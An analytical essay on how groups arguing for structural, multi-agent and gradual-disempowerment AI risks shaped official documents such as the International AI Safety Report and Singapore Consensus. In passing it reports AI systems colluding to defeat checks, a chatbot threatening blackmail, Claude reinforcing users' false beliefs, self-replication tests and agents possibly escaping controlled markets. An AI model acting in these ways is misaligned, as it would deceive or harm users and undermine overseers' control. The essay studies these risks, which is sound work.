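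Lewis Hammond and his colleagues presented early versions of their work to the Machine Learning Society at Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute, the MATS training programme, the London Initiative for Safe AI and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. They also presented at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on multi-agent security and an alignment workshop in New Orleans. Most of these venues belong to the AI safety community, so much of the feedback probably came from people already worried about AI.

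At one alignment workshop, apparently around the time of NeurIPS 2023, Hammond joked that he had missed the memo asking speakers for solutions and had brought a list of risks. He promised an "extremely non-technical" overview, even though his listeners were alignment researchers. He summarized the report's main claims and list of risks, then invited the audience to comment on the draft, apply for grants and suggest tests for Britain's new AI Safety Institute. A short list of problems suited the talk better than a proof because he needed collaborators more than he needed to win an argument.

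The finished report has a chapter for each of three professional audiences. For safety researchers, Hammond and colleagues point out that many plans for safer AI already involve several systems, such as one AI checking another's work, and that these plans could fail if the systems colluded.

For people who work on governance, the groups discuss who would pay for damage caused by AI agents. Courts usually ask who failed to take reasonable care, but little case law addresses what an agent's developer or user should expect it to do. If several agents cause harm together, courts could extend an existing rule that lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers.

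For ethicists, the groups explain how small injustices can add up. Suppose a tenant has to get past four AI systems that check references, credit, insurance and deposit, and each gives people from her neighbourhood a 5% lower chance of passing. Each gap might look tolerable by itself, but together they make her about 19% less likely to get the flat (1 − 0.95⁴). An ethicist with no interest in existential risk could still work on this problem.

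The long author list may also have reassured researchers, because nine of the 44 people on it give an affiliation with Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta. But readers could easily read too much into the list. Akbir Khan, who led the chapter on AI safety, lists Anthropic but did most of his work on the report at the Foundation, and thirteen of those listed are advisers, who mostly gave guidance on particular sections.

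Hammond and colleagues used real events and experiments where they could, "not merely hypothetical speculation". They found the catastrophe stories of Critch and his co-authors illuminating but wanted more concrete examples "at a more modest scale". This makes their report much easier to check than Hendrycks's story about the companies. They also proposed fairly narrow research projects so that others could contribute. The three original experiments came from people who became co-authors, which is the clearest sign that the approach appealed to researchers, though these contributors joined a project that already had funding and a plan.

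An online seminar in June 2025 followed the Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Exploring Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The invitation called the risks "significant and under-appreciated" and contrasted autonomous AI with most people's experience of AI so far. It left out the report's caveat that most of the risks had not yet emerged. Both listed speakers, Gillian Hadfield and Michael Dennis, had co-written the report.

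### From a forum to a conference

The Prague group's first readers were on the AI safety forums. They already knew what alignment meant and had strong opinions about it, as Yudkowsky's objection showed. The group could present the same questions at Charles University as academic research on complex systems, and its ICML paper reached machine-learning researchers who don't read the forums. The group has also held workshops on life after advanced AI, which economists and political scientists can discuss without first deciding whether AIs will be hostile.

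*Gradual Disempowerment* draws mostly on economics, history and politics, which is unusual for a paper at a machine-learning conference and puts its strongest claims outside its readers' expertise. An ICML reviewer can tell whether an experiment with two simulated cars has a proper control, but probably knows much less about whether oil revenue makes governments undemocratic.

Journalists made the paper sound more like a discovery. The Decoder's *Study warns* opens with "a new study" that suggests "potentially life-threatening consequences", although Kulveit and colleagues had written an argument and measured nothing. The rest of the article is more careful and keeps the distinction between *relative* disempowerment, where people grow richer but lose influence, and *absolute* disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Someone who thinks mass poverty is unlikely can still worry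 about losing influence.

The Decoder also lists the group's proposed remedies. Researchers would measure how much influence people still have in business, culture and politics. Governments would limit AI's influence through regulation and tax, while better democratic processes and AI delegates would strengthen human influence. The group also wants basic research on how to align whole societies. Machine-learning researchers could help with the measurements and the delegates, but most of the list is work for people outside their field.

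### Did technical readers get more modest claims?

| | Hendrycks, 2023 paper | Hendrycks, TIME essay | Hammond and colleagues, 2025 report | Kulveit and colleagues, ICML paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Wide | General public | Researchers and officials | Machine-learning researchers |
| Central claim | The most influential AIs will probably be selfish | Competition may favour selfish AIs that people can't control | Groups of AIs pose risks that tests of single AIs will miss | People could lose power even if no AI seeks it |
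| Source of authority | Evolutionary biology | Evolutionary biology and a business story | Game theory, complex systems and computer security | Social science and history |
| Strength of claim | Selection "may be a dominant force" | Selection "may" dominate, but lost control is lost for good | Most of the risks have not emerged, but the need to study them is urgent | Humanity "faces" existential risk |
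| Evidence | Animals, older software and invented stories | Addictive algorithms and fruit flies | Thirteen case studies, three of them new experiments | Historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives |
| Remedy | Better goals, internal checks, institutions and cooperation | Regulation and public funding | Joint testing, secure protocols and work with other fields | Measuring and protecting human influence |

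What the Center and the Foundation wrote is consistent with the idea that groups make more modest claims to more technical readers. Hendrycks was more certain about permanent loss of control in TIME than in his paper, and the Center's newsletter was blunter still. Hammond and colleagues, who wrote for specialists, chose smaller examples and admitted that they couldn't say how likely the risks were. They still called the risks "critically important" and said that people "urgently" needed to evaluate them.

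The Prague group doesn't fit this pattern. In 2022 it told forum readers only that there was a significant chance that different alignment problems interact strongly. Three years later it put an unqualified statement of existential risk in the title of a paper for one of the most technical audiences in the field. The title may be unqualified because position papers are supposed to take a position, but the group also kept the claim that disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction.

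Comparing the groups is a poor way to judge how audience shaped their arguments, because their claims differ too. Hendrycks's paper and his TIME essay are the best comparison, since he made the same argument in both within about two months. But both were for a wide audience, and they differed mainly in a few sentences about the final outcome.

The groups' arguments seem to have depended more on what they were trying to predict than on their audiences. Hammond and colleagues could test some of their claims on simulated cars. Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit could run an experiment on whether humanity will permanently lose power, so their strongest claims had to go well beyond their evidence, whatever the audience.

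## How far did the arguments enter mainstream AI safety, and how much was these groups' doing?

The main international documents on AI safety now cover multi-agent risk, and the Cooperative AI Foundation probably influenced how they describe it. Mainstream AI safety has adopted structural arguments mostly in a modest form, as a warning that competition makes companies less careful. It has hardly adopted the selection argument at all. Much of the uptake came in 2026, after the groups had published their main papers. By then AI agents were spreading so quickly that officials would probably have had to discuss them even without the groups' work.

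### Interacting agents in official documents

Governments started the *International AI Safety Report* after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise him. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that systems of several agents "introduce new kinds of reliability failures".

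Their example is a literature review in which a lead agent splits up a question and gives each part to another agent. This saves time, but one agent's error can spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake. Suppose five agents each misread a certain kind of table 10% of the time, and the lead agent accepts whatever most of them report. The majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single agent, if they all misread the same tables.

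Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite the Foundation's 2025 report at least three times in this chapter, and it is their only source for the concern that agents might collude. By the standard set out in the first section, this is good evidence of uptake, because an official document names the risk and cites one of the groups for it. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so the document doesn't require anyone to act. They also warn that there is little evidence of such failures in systems people actually use.

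The literature review adopts a fairly mild version of the argument. Its agents all work for one owner, who would be glad to fix them. Many of the dangers that concerned Hammond and colleagues come from agents whose owners want different things, and getting rival owners to fix those dangers is much harder.

Singapore's government has organised a second series of expert documents. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025), by Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, sets out a research agenda after a conference that April. Two officials write in *Strengthening global AI safety* that it reflects the priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. According to BABL AI's *Singapore Consensus Outlines Global Roadmap for AI Safety Research*, the agenda includes monitoring the whole AI ecosystem and red-teaming (trying to make systems fail in order to find their weaknesses),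 "especially in multi-agent contexts".

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) went further in the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, adding a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The sixth is "Multi-Agent Stability". They also want developers to test several agents together, and agents to carry some form of identification so that people can trace the agents' actions. But they admit that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for some of the other principles and are still being researched.

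Their reasons for caring about agents are partly commercial. Companies hesitate to use agents they can't trust, so Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe safety research as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". An official who wants more AI in the economy can take multi-agent risk seriously for this reason without agreeing that competition is dangerous.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the clearest sign that people outside the Foundation use its categories. It is a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others think. The study treats multi-agent risk as a separate category covering conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. Nearly all of these correspond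 to failure modes or risk factors in the Foundation's report, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The experts disagreed about how much the category matters. One suspected that people would lose track of millions of agents, whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen or intended. Another thought that multi-agent systems mostly make other risks worse and are less of a risk in themselves. A comment about schools gave the example of tutoring bots, writing assistants and grading software repeating one another's errors. These are opinions, but they show that people were applying the idea to their own fields.

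The Cooperative AI Foundation has also tried to turn the idea into policy. In 2026 it held a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, at the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI's conference in Paris. The workshop led to a memo that recommends work in five areas, according to the Foundation's announcement of 2 September 2026, *New Memo*.

The earlier example of two pharmacies' purchasing agents, which cause a shortage of antibiotics by reacting to each other's orders, helps to show what these would do:

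- *Identify*: each agent has a standard ID, so a wholesaler can tell whose agents placed the orders.
- *Evaluate*: developers test the two agents together and may discover the spiral before release.
- *Monitor*: an automatic system notices the spiral and stops it within minutes.
- *Report*: the pharmacies have to tell somebody about a near miss.
- *Incentivise*: liability, insurance or purchasing rules make careless ordering expensive.

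These are sensible proposals, and the first four are mainly about interaction. Only the fifth would directly help with the other pharmacy problem, in which each firm drops a safety check because its rival has done so. But the memo came out of a workshop, and no government has to follow it. Brookings was a new partner, but Joel Leibo, whom the Foundation thanks as a contributor, had also co-written the Foundation's 2025 report.

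### Competition is accepted, but disempowerment is still speculative

Official reports had noted one structural problem, the pressure to delegate decisions to AI, before either of the 2025 papers came out. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) mentions it in the summary of its loss-of-control section. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to systems that are too fast, opaque or complex to oversee properly. It adds that companies and governments might delegate more than they would like in order to keep up with competitors.

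A bank, for example, might want a person to review every large loan. If its rivals' AI systems approve loans in seconds, it may have to drop the review or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about firms in *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose preprint also came out in January 2025.

Passive loss of control received less attention in the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues devote their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and put the passive kind in a footnote, which refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy. They had narrowed the whole report that year to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the change doesn't necessarily reflect their view of the argument.

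The chapter on autonomy is mainly about individuals. In one study, after three months of using AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when that took extra effort. These effects are worrying, but gradual disempowerment could happen without them. For example, a doctor might keep all her skills and still lose influence over a hospital that no longer needs her.

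Bengio, Clare and colleagues come closest to the wider argument near the end of the chapter. Citing Kasirzadeh, they suggest that small losses of autonomy might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. They call this "highly speculative" and note that nobody has good methods for detecting it. That is fair, since Kasirzadeh gave no estimate of the thresholds. The chapter therefore presents the idea to official readers without endorsing it.

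They are much more confident about competition. A company that delays a model for further testing, they write, may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and countries face a similar choice if they think others are taking less care. They class this as a market failure. Another, they say, is that companies don't pay for many of the harms their products cause. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without her consent, for example, she bears most of the harm.

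This is a structural argument, though it isn't called one, and it was probably already the most widely accepted part of the groups' case. Economists have written about market failures for about a century, so officials didn't need the Center for AI Safety to explain them, although *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* may have reminded some officials of them.

Gradual disempowerment has had a warmer reception in circles close to the groups that made the argument. 80,000 Hours' career guide, *Gradual disempowerment*, summarises the six claims, credits the Prague group with leading the work and lists it as a place to do research. 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are, and notes that advanced AI might help people avoid them. The organisation grew out of the effective altruism movement, and its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which under its earlier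 name also funded the Center for AI Safety. The guide could send talented people into the field, but it is weak evidence that the argument has spread beyond people already interested.

### The selection argument remains at the edge

Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in their chapter on loss of control, but only as one of six sources for the point that scenarios vary in severity, scale and speed. The chapter doesn't discuss natural selection. It cites *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* four times, including on a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user and on the possibility of someone deliberately building an AI to escape control.

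Official reports draw on the Center for AI Safety's work, but they use its incidents and general warnings and omit its evolutionary theory. A reader who counted five references to Hendrycks and his colleagues might therefore overestimate the influence of the selection argument.

The Delphi study's definition of multi-agent risk lists "selection pressures" among other items, and the list closely resembles the Foundation's. The definition does not include the claim that selfish AIs will win. The idea of selection pressures seems to have spread further as a minor part of the multi-agent argument than as a separate argument.

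The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench measures whether an AI system could copy itself without help. The test is relevant to selection, although its designers had a different purpose. Hendrycks and his critics Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would be dangerous if they could reproduce outside human control, so such a test could give an early warning.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues report 2025 results in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on some of the tasks involved in obtaining computing power but couldn't reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks. Those results are already old. More importantly, the test covers only the ability to make copies, not which copies would spread or whether they would be more selfish than the original.

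Some of the remedies now under discussion would also affect selection. If a health service buys only agents that pass a joint safety test, developers have a reason to stop copying the ones that fail. The purchasing standards in the Foundation's memo could work this way. A government might therefore adopt the best answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument without considering the argument itself.

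Official writers probably left out the selection theory because they are supposed to summarise evidence, and companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the question (which AI systems customers keep, and why). The multi-agent argument, by contrast, had at least a few experiments behind it by 2025, some of them quite small.

### What companies have taken up

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. These typically contain "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

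Thresholds of this kind suit single models much better than groups. In the Foundation's security case study, two models produced vulnerable code far more often together than alone, and each could have passed a test of single models. A company could test combinations of its own models, but it can't easily test them alongside a competitor's, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

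The same difficulty applies to the capabilities that Bengio, Clare and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control, which include deception, persuasion and autonomous replication. A developer can test one system for all of them and still not know whether a thousand ordinary agents might cause a disaster together.

Some researchers at AI companies have addressed the problem directly. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that AI with general, human-level abilities might first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills. One agent might be good at finding information, another at writing code and a third at negotiating. Developers who watched only for a single very capable model could then fail to notice it.

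The Google DeepMind researchers propose controlled markets in which agents trade with one another, with audits, reputations and limits on contact with the outside economy. The proposal addresses the Foundation's concerns about emergent agency and trust. The paper doesn't test this design, so we don't know whether such a market would keep agents from leaving if they had a strong reason to. Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written the Foundation's report. The paper is good evidence that Google DeepMind lets its staff work on the subject, but it doesn't show that anyone there had changed their mind.

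*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested something closer to gradual disempowerment. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated, privacy-preserving system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that might lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. In some conversations Claude encouraged users' belief that they were being persecuted, and in others it wrote entire personal messages that users seem to have sent unchanged.

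Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. They were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. The rate seemed to rise over time.

Most interestingly, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. High ratings may lead to copies in the sense of the Price equation if a company trains its models on ratings or loses customers when ratings fall. This result is better evidence for Hendrycks's concern than most of the examples in his paper, because it involves what people like about an AI system they actually use.

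The study still leaves the main claims untested. The researchers studied transcripts, so they usually couldn't tell whether a user was worse off a month later. They looked only at Anthropic's assistant and didn't show that the company kept the harmful behaviour because users liked it. Studying conversations also can't show whether governments will stop needing taxpayers. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had both co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, were among the study's authors, so people who had made the argument helped bring it into an AI company's research.

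### Did the groups cause the change?

The order of events is a useful first check.

| Date | The groups | Official and expert documents |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hendrycks's selection paper | |
| June 2023 | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | |
| 2024 | | Interim international report mentions pressure to delegate decisions |
| January 2025 | *Gradual Disempowerment* preprint | First full international report describes passive loss of control |
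| February 2025 | Foundation's report on multi-agent risks | |
| June 2025 | | Singapore Consensus recommends tests in multi-agent settings |
| February 2026 | | Second international report describes multi-agent failures |
| June 2026 | | Delphi study treats multi-agent risk as a separate category |
| July 2026 | | Second Singapore Consensus adopts a principle of multi-agent stability |
| September 2026 | Foundation announces its memo with Brookings | |

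The 2025 papers came too late to explain why official writers worried about delegation. The Center for AI Safety's work from 2023 was early enough to have influenced them, but so were older papers such as those by Critch and Krueger and by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The case for the Foundation's influence is stronger, because its report came out before the documents that discuss multi-agent risk in most detail, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite it.

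The groups' work came before officials took up the subject, but that doesn't prove it was the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before Hendrycks's paper. The public interest that followed made governments far more willing to listen to warnings about AI, which probably helped all the groups. But ChatGPT was a single assistant that answered one person at a time, so it doesn't explain why officials later took an interest in groups of agents.

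The spread of agents is a much better explanation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say they added their companion report because the use of agents had become a major industry focus, citing a sharp rise in the number of agents in 2025 and the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent project. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also describe a great increase in commercial and research interest, and their example of a multi-agent system is one that Anthropic built. Once companies were selling teams of agents, somebody would have asked what happens when the teams make mistakes.

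Rivalry between companies was just as visible. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others were hurrying to release models, and anyone who followed the news could suspect, without a theory of social dilemmas, that this left less time for testing. The groups' influence is therefore hardest to detect in the structural argument, even though that argument is now widely accepted.

The groups seem to have had little effect on whether officials discussed AI agents, but rather more on which dangers they listed. If none of the groups had existed, an official writing guidance in 2026 for banks that use AI agents would probably still warn that one agent can pass an error to another and that criminals can hijack agents, because banks would already have complained about both. She might well not think of two banks' agents learning to keep fees high without being told to, or of customers gradually selecting agents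 that flatter them.

The groups' influence is harder to judge because people connected to them also worked on the mainstream documents. Douglas, Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh were three of the 24 members of the 2026 international report's writing group, and Vincent Conitzer, who advises the Foundation, was a senior adviser. Hendrycks, Hammond and Dafoe were among the report's informal reviewers. Hendrycks is also listed as a contributor to both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Jaan Tallinn, who has helped fund the Center for AI Safety and the Prague group, contributed to the second edition. The groups also overlap with one another, since Kulveit worked on both main 2025 papers.

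When a report cites work by people who helped write or review it, the citation is weaker evidence that outsiders were persuaded. But contributing to a report didn't guarantee these people's ideas a prominent place in it. Hendrycks reviewed a report that leaves out his theory of selection, and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* helped write one that puts passive loss of control in a footnote. More than a hundred experts contributed, many with no connection to the groups, and Bengio had final responsibility. The multi-agent argument emerged from this process more intact than the others, which suggests that it appealed to people who had no stake in it.

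In early 2025, after two years in which all three groups had been active, Hammond and colleagues themselves called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", which is a reason to doubt that the groups had succeeded by then. They blamed the neglect partly on the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems and partly on researchers not yet having solved the simpler problem of making one system safe. Manheim had complained of similar neglect in 2018, and Critch and Krueger in 2020.

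Official documents support the claim that the subject was neglected, which matters because people who want funding for a subject have a reason to call it neglected. A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues still found only limited evidence about multi-agent failures, and in September 2026 the Foundation announced that existing rules weren't equipped for these risks. By then, incidents in 2026 involving many interacting agents had made the subject more urgent, which can't be credited to the arguments made from 2023 to 2025.
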